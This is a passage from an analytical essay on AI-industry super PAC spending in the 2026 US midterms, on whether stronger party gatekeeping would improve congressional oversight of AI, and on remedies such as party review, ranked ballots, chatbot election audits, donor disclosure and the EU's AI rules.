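After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. By late October they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending for the whole cycle went to contested general election races. He suggests that the money in safe seats may have been meant to win a few allies in Congress who could block a bill even if they could not pass one. Money spent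 on a candidate who is sure to win in November cannot affect who gets elected, and can at most make the winner more willing to listen.

Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race, putting about $5 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

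Public First reads too much into the November losses. Democrats did well across the country, and Republicans in close races would have struggled whoever paid for their adverts. Public First itself supported some of the defeated Republicans. The losses are no better evidence that AI money backfires than the primary wins are evidence that it works.

The nickname suggests one way the companies' money could backfire. Andrews used her opponent's link to an unpopular industry as a kind of reverse party cue, signalling whom to vote against. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll earlier in the year, so the signal may be strong only where a data centre is planned nearby.

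### Warnings to other politicians

The networks may be spending more to send a message than to win races. White told NPR that one new member of Congress would have little influence over AI rules, and that the message was meant for anyone thinking of taking a side. Kovacevich agrees. He describes Leading the Future as warning politicians that it will target those who regulate without consulting the industry, and Public First as promising to protect those who push for regulation.

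If the warning works, some people will abandon a bill or decide not to run, and election results won't show it. According to Gizmodo, Bores claimed before the primary that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. This is one candidate's account, and leaders might have given the same advice because few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

Other politicians were not deterred. Lasher kept to his position in the most expensive AI fight of the year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He made the industry's money an issue in his state Senate campaign and won in June.

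These two won, so they are the least likely to show signs of fear. To detect deterrence, a researcher would need to follow legislators who have not been attacked and see whether fewer of them sponsor AI bills after a nearby colleague is targeted. Legislators in states with no such fight could serve as the comparison group. It would be easier to find people who abandoned a bill than people who never entered a race, because a bill leaves a public record.

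## What weaker party gatekeeping means for oversight of AI

The members of Congress who won in November 2026 will decide which rules American AI companies must follow. Democrats won both chambers and flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Their majorities take office on 3 January 2027.

Elected officials and the bodies they set up oversee AI by making and enforcing rules for its developers. People who fear that weak parties will harm this oversight argue that it needs capable officials who do not depend on the companies, and that in safe seats, primaries choose those officials. In their view, party leaders used to screen primary candidates for competence and build agreements that outlasted an election, but AI now weakens that screening or shifts it to the companies that the winners have to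 oversee.

### Capable officials

Congress has little expertise in AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on a podcast that he had never used a chatbot. He also told reporters that Congress is "not the expert on this subject" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has worked on AI bills for years and once chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles the subject.

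Stricter screening of candidates would not necessarily close this gap, because members can learn about AI after they take office. Party leaders influence which members do so by assigning committee seats, a power they have kept despite primaries.

Primaries choose some of the people who shape AI policy. Valerie Foushee, one of three leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary after Public First, one of the two AI super PAC networks, spent money on her behalf. In June 2026 the commission rejected a bipartisan draft bill on the day its sponsors released it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). With a slightly different primary result, the commission would have lost one of its leaders. A few members do most of the drafting on technical subjects, so one seat can matter even though it rarely decides a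 vote in the 435-member House.

### The case for party review

In a Brookings essay, Raymond La Raja and Jonathan Rauch argue that party professionals should assess candidates alongside primary voters. A candidate's colleagues, they say, notice things voters can't easily see, such as whether the candidate has sound judgement. Voters also struggle to find the candidate who agrees with them, and in one study of the 2008 presidential primaries they did barely better than chance.

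Party leaders have sometimes used their influence to stop dangerous candidates. Henry Ford, the carmaker, spread antisemitic ideas and considered running for president in 1924, but gave up because neither party's leaders would accept him. In 1976 Democratic operatives in Florida pressed other candidates to stay out of the state's primary so that Jimmy Carter could beat George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, who had built his career on racism.

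The same approach can work in House races. In 2018 the Democrats' congressional campaign committee persuaded a weak candidate in California to withdraw and campaigned against a Texas candidate, Laura Moser, whom it considered too liberal. The party won both seats, but the committee's opposition alone was not enough to keep Moser out of the run-off.

La Raja and Rauch draw on *How Democracies Die* (2018), in which the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that a party's most important job is to keep demagogues out of power. Their examples include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru, but both men ran at the head of new parties, so no established party could have stopped them by refusing a nomination. The argument fits the United States better, because an outsider there almost always needs a major party's nomination to win the presidency.

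Weaker party gatekeeping matters here because a president can resist oversight of AI by anyone else. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Kight and colleagues report that he insists he alone should have the authority to regulate AI.

Andrew Hall's *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015) gives parties a more practical reason to screen candidates. Hall compared House primaries narrowly won by an extreme candidate with those narrowly won by a more moderate one, using each candidate's donors to measure extremism. The winner of a very close primary is nearly random, so the two groups of districts should be similar in other ways. Nominating the extreme candidate lowered the party's general-election vote share by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

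That penalty may not change who wins a safe seat. A party that normally wins 65 percent of the vote would still win 52 to 56 percent with an extreme nominee. Party review could therefore make the most difference in safe seats, where general-election voters are least likely to reject the primary winner. But Hall's estimate is for extreme nominees, who can be competent and eager to regulate AI.

### The case against

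If primaries were a major cause of polarisation, stricter party control might make Congress better at reaching lasting agreements, but the evidence that they are is weak. *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress* (Hirano, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) found little evidence that introducing primaries, low primary turnout or the threat of a primary challenge made members vote in a more partisan way. *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?* (McGhee, Masket and colleagues, 2014) found that state legislators were about as extreme whether or not people outside the party could vote in its primaries.

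California went further with its top-two primary, but a 2017 essay in The American Interest reports little or no effect on polarisation among the state's legislators or its members of Congress. These studies measure how politicians vote, so they are weaker evidence about competence or negotiating skill. Still, they make it hard to argue that party control of nominations would bring the parties much closer together.

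La Raja and Rauch cite some evidence on the other side. Dennis Spies and André Kaiser compared 53 parties in nine western European countries and found that parties whose leaders chose the candidates represented voters slightly better, though the data ended in 1990.

Party control has also excluded voters. For decades the Democratic nomination decided most elections in the South, as it does in safe Democratic seats today, and the Texas party kept Black citizens from voting in its primaries until the Supreme Court stopped it in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). Hassell and Visalvanich's finding that parties do not now discriminate against minority candidates is reassuring, but it describes parties that have to compete in open primaries.

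Party leaders can also use their power for reasons unrelated to competence. Until 2024, party organisations in most New Jersey counties could group their favoured candidates together in a prominent place on the primary ballot. In the 2024 Senate race, several gave that place to Tammy Murphy, the governor's wife, who had never held elected office. Her main rival, Congressman Andy Kim, sued. A federal judge blocked the ballot design shortly after Murphy withdrew, and Kim won the seat.

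La Raja and Rauch accept that party professionals might exclude new ideas, but argue that parties survive by absorbing insurgents. They point out that Bernie Sanders's ideas set much of the Democratic agenda in 2020 even though he lost the 2016 nomination. But Sanders gained that influence by running in primaries that party leaders could not keep him out of.

La Raja also asked a sample of voters to divide 100 points of influence over nominations among four groups. They gave 43 to party voters, 21 to independents, 19 to party officials and 16 to nonpartisan experts. Only 14 percent gave all 100 points to voters, which suggests that Americans would accept a role for parties, though a modest one.

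Industries can win over party leaders as well as candidates, and there are fewer leaders to persuade. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's main adviser on AI. He argues that companies worried about the pace of development should slow themselves down, and Speaker Johnson has made the same argument, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Many Republicans opposed regulation long before AI, so this does not prove that the industry has captured the party. But money could add to the industry's influence. Since the Supreme Court struck down the caps on coordinated spending, party committees can spend more of their donors' money in coordination with candidates.

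AI has not weakened parties' control over who runs for office as much as feared. Campaign chatbots reach few voters, and AI companies' money in the 2026 primaries mostly helped favourites. General-purpose chatbots could matter more as voters use them to compare candidates. An AI company would then have some influence, intended or not, over the election of the lawmakers who regulate it.

### Where the parties stand

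Neither party has a single position on AI. The table lists leading figures, based on reports by Basu, Kight and colleagues, Roll Call, and Giella (2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

| Figure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Republicans** | |
| Donald Trump | Calls the dangers of AI a "hoax" and opposes new rules |
| John Thune, Senate leader | Wants a "light touch", including federal oversight of the most advanced models |
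| Mike Johnson, Speaker | Wants a summit with AI companies first and rejects an emergency moratorium |
| Steve Scalise, House majority leader | Wants federal law to override some state AI laws |
| Josh Hawley, senator | Is investigating AI's "existential risk" |
| **Democrats and allies** | |
| Hakeem Jeffries, House leader | Wants to slow the pace of development |
| Chris Van Hollen, senator | Wants mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers |
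| Lori Trahan, representative | Sponsors a compromise with Republicans |
| Ted Lieu, representative | Leads the AI commission with Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, which rejected the compromise draft |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |

The main division among Republicans is between the president and some of his allies. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Voting against a president of their own party would be harder, though. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

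Democrats mostly agree that the matter is urgent but disagree about the remedy. The June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it. In July the two sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards, so the dispute over state laws continues.

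Sanders proposed in June that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Trump said soon afterwards that he planned to discuss government stakes with the companies. Their positions on AI do not divide along the usual left-right lines.

By November, AI had become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Van Hollen, asking both for a plan to regulate AI from their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Van Hollen replied with his plan for mandatory evaluation and a joint congressional committee.

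Voters gave the candidates some reason to care. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the Blue Rose poll earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues. The exit polls combined AI with data centres, which can affect local electricity bills, and did not make voters choose between issues. Public alarm also grew between the Blue Rose poll and the midterms.

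### Would stronger parties be stricter?

Stronger party control among Republicans would probably mean weaker oversight of AI while Trump leads the party. He promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate if every member votes. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least 11 Republicans to defy Trump. Thomas Massie and Bill Cassidy both lost primaries in 2026 after defying him on other matters.

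Members of Congress who ignore their party leaders can protect oversight of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House had supported the ban, but Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley led the opposition to it. A year later, overriding state AI laws was still the industry's main political demand, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

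Stronger leadership could help Democrats more, because they need to agree on a plan during a two-year majority. They can also investigate without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that members want to open into AI companies, data centres and the White House's ties to the industry. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised to investigate the chip maker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

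Leaders with more control can also keep the public out. In 2023, Schumer took charge of the Senate's work on AI and held much of it in private, which Hickok and Rotenberg call a consequential mistake. The effort produced no comprehensive law.

Rules last longer when both parties agree to them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The bill that Thune has worked on with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar has a better chance of lasting because leading figures in both parties want it. Basu, however, thought federal agreement unlikely before early 2029. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass lighter rules.

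Hassell found that party insiders generally prefer moderates. If insiders had more control over who runs, Congress might have fewer members like Sanders and more like Trahan and Obernolte. Its AI bills would probably be narrower, but they might be more likely to pass. Whether that would improve oversight depends on how dangerous AI is and how soon rules are needed.

### Party review and ranked ballots

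Having party leaders review candidates would protect vetting most directly. La Raja and Rauch suggest that leading party figures could rate presidential candidates, hold early votes of confidence or influence who takes part in debates. Parties have tightened their rules before. Jewitt and Masket (2019) tracked every state party's presidential nomination rules since 1976 and found that parties made them less open almost as often as more open. Nine states made their Republican contests less open between 2012 and 2016, the largest such shift. Trump won the nomination anyway, which suggests that excluding independents is a poor substitute for judging the candidates.

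State law usually determines who may enter a congressional primary. Connecticut gives parties a larger role than most states do. A candidate there qualifies for the primary by winning 15 percent of the delegates at a party convention or by collecting enough signatures. A party elsewhere could publish its own assessment of each candidate, including any AI industry money supporting them, and leave voters to decide.

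Free speech law supports this kind of review. In *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on party endorsements in primaries. New Jersey's ballot went further than an endorsement by giving the party's favourites an advantage on an official document. But the value of party review depends on the reviewers, and a Republican panel in 2026 might have cared mostly about loyalty to Trump.

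Ranked-choice voting, which Alaska uses, preserves the need to build agreement. Ballots for the weakest candidates transfer to other candidates, so a faction with 30 percent of the vote can no longer win just because its opponents are divided. The American Interest claims that Trump would almost certainly have lost the 2016 nomination under this system, but there are no ranked ballots to prove it.

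Ranked ballots do not give party leaders back their influence. In New York City's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, Zohran Mamdani used the system to make alliances with other candidates and beat Andrew Cuomo, whom many party figures had endorsed. La Raja and Rauch also worry that ranked ballots make voting more complicated and could attract more candidates with little chance of winning. Maine and Alaska use ranked ballots in federal elections, while more than a dozen states have banned them. A federal judge rejected a free speech challenge to Maine's system in 2018.

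### Auditing what chatbots tell voters

Regular outside audits would protect the cues that voters get from chatbots. Before each primary, auditors could ask the main chatbots about every candidate on the state's official list, then publish which names the chatbots left out and which facts they got wrong. They could also repeat the questions with different descriptions of the voter to see whether the answers vary by user. Nonprofits and researchers already run tests like this, but only for a few races that they choose.

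No federal law requires such audits. The evaluations in the FRONTIER Act and Van Hollen's plan concern safety, so they may not cover answers about elections. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and pay for independent audits. It covers a chatbot only if the service qualifies as one of these.

A rule that told chatbots what to say about candidates would raise serious free speech problems, even though American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. Officials could also misuse audits. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded information from AI companies because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. This risk would be lower with independent auditors who publish the errors they find and have no power to punish.

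### Disclosing AI adverts and donors

Labels on AI adverts would help voters recognise fakes such as the scene showing Massie with two Democratic congresswomen. More than twenty states have laws on AI-made election content. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI adverts, reasoning that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to any technology.

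Courts have been sceptical of the stricter laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content, in a case that began with a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge found that the law restricted too much protected speech, including satire. A narrow rule for paid adverts that realistically show events that never happened would have a better chance of surviving in court. Requiring a label on every use of AI would most burden candidates who cannot afford a film crew, and would do little to help voters judge whether an advert was true.

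Disclosure of donors matters more for oversight, because it tells voters who wants a candidate to win. Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take money from nonprofits that don't name theirs. Both main AI networks include such a nonprofit. Versions of the DISCLOSE Act, which would require groups that spend on elections to name their large donors, have passed the House but not the Senate.

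Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) upheld disclosure rules for political adverts, even as the court removed limits on corporate spending. The main objection to disclosure is that opponents may harass donors. The court took this seriously in 2021, when it struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the state. A law that covers only election spending and large gifts would be easier to defend. Companies could still support candidates under such a law, but Foushee's voters would have known more about who was helping her.

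### Europe's rules on AI and votes

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American federal law. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, keep records and make sure people can supervise them. Tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics, are exempt. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

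The category covers a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes. It probably leaves out general assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more people use, because their makers do not intend them to influence elections. An American version would also be hard to defend in court, because the First Amendment gives campaign speech its strongest protection. Judges would be suspicious of a law that required a campaign to complete a technical assessment before its chatbot could talk to voters.

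A separate EU regulation, fully in force since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry a label naming who paid for them. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This probably hurts new parties more than established ones, which already have members, press coverage and, in many countries, public funding.
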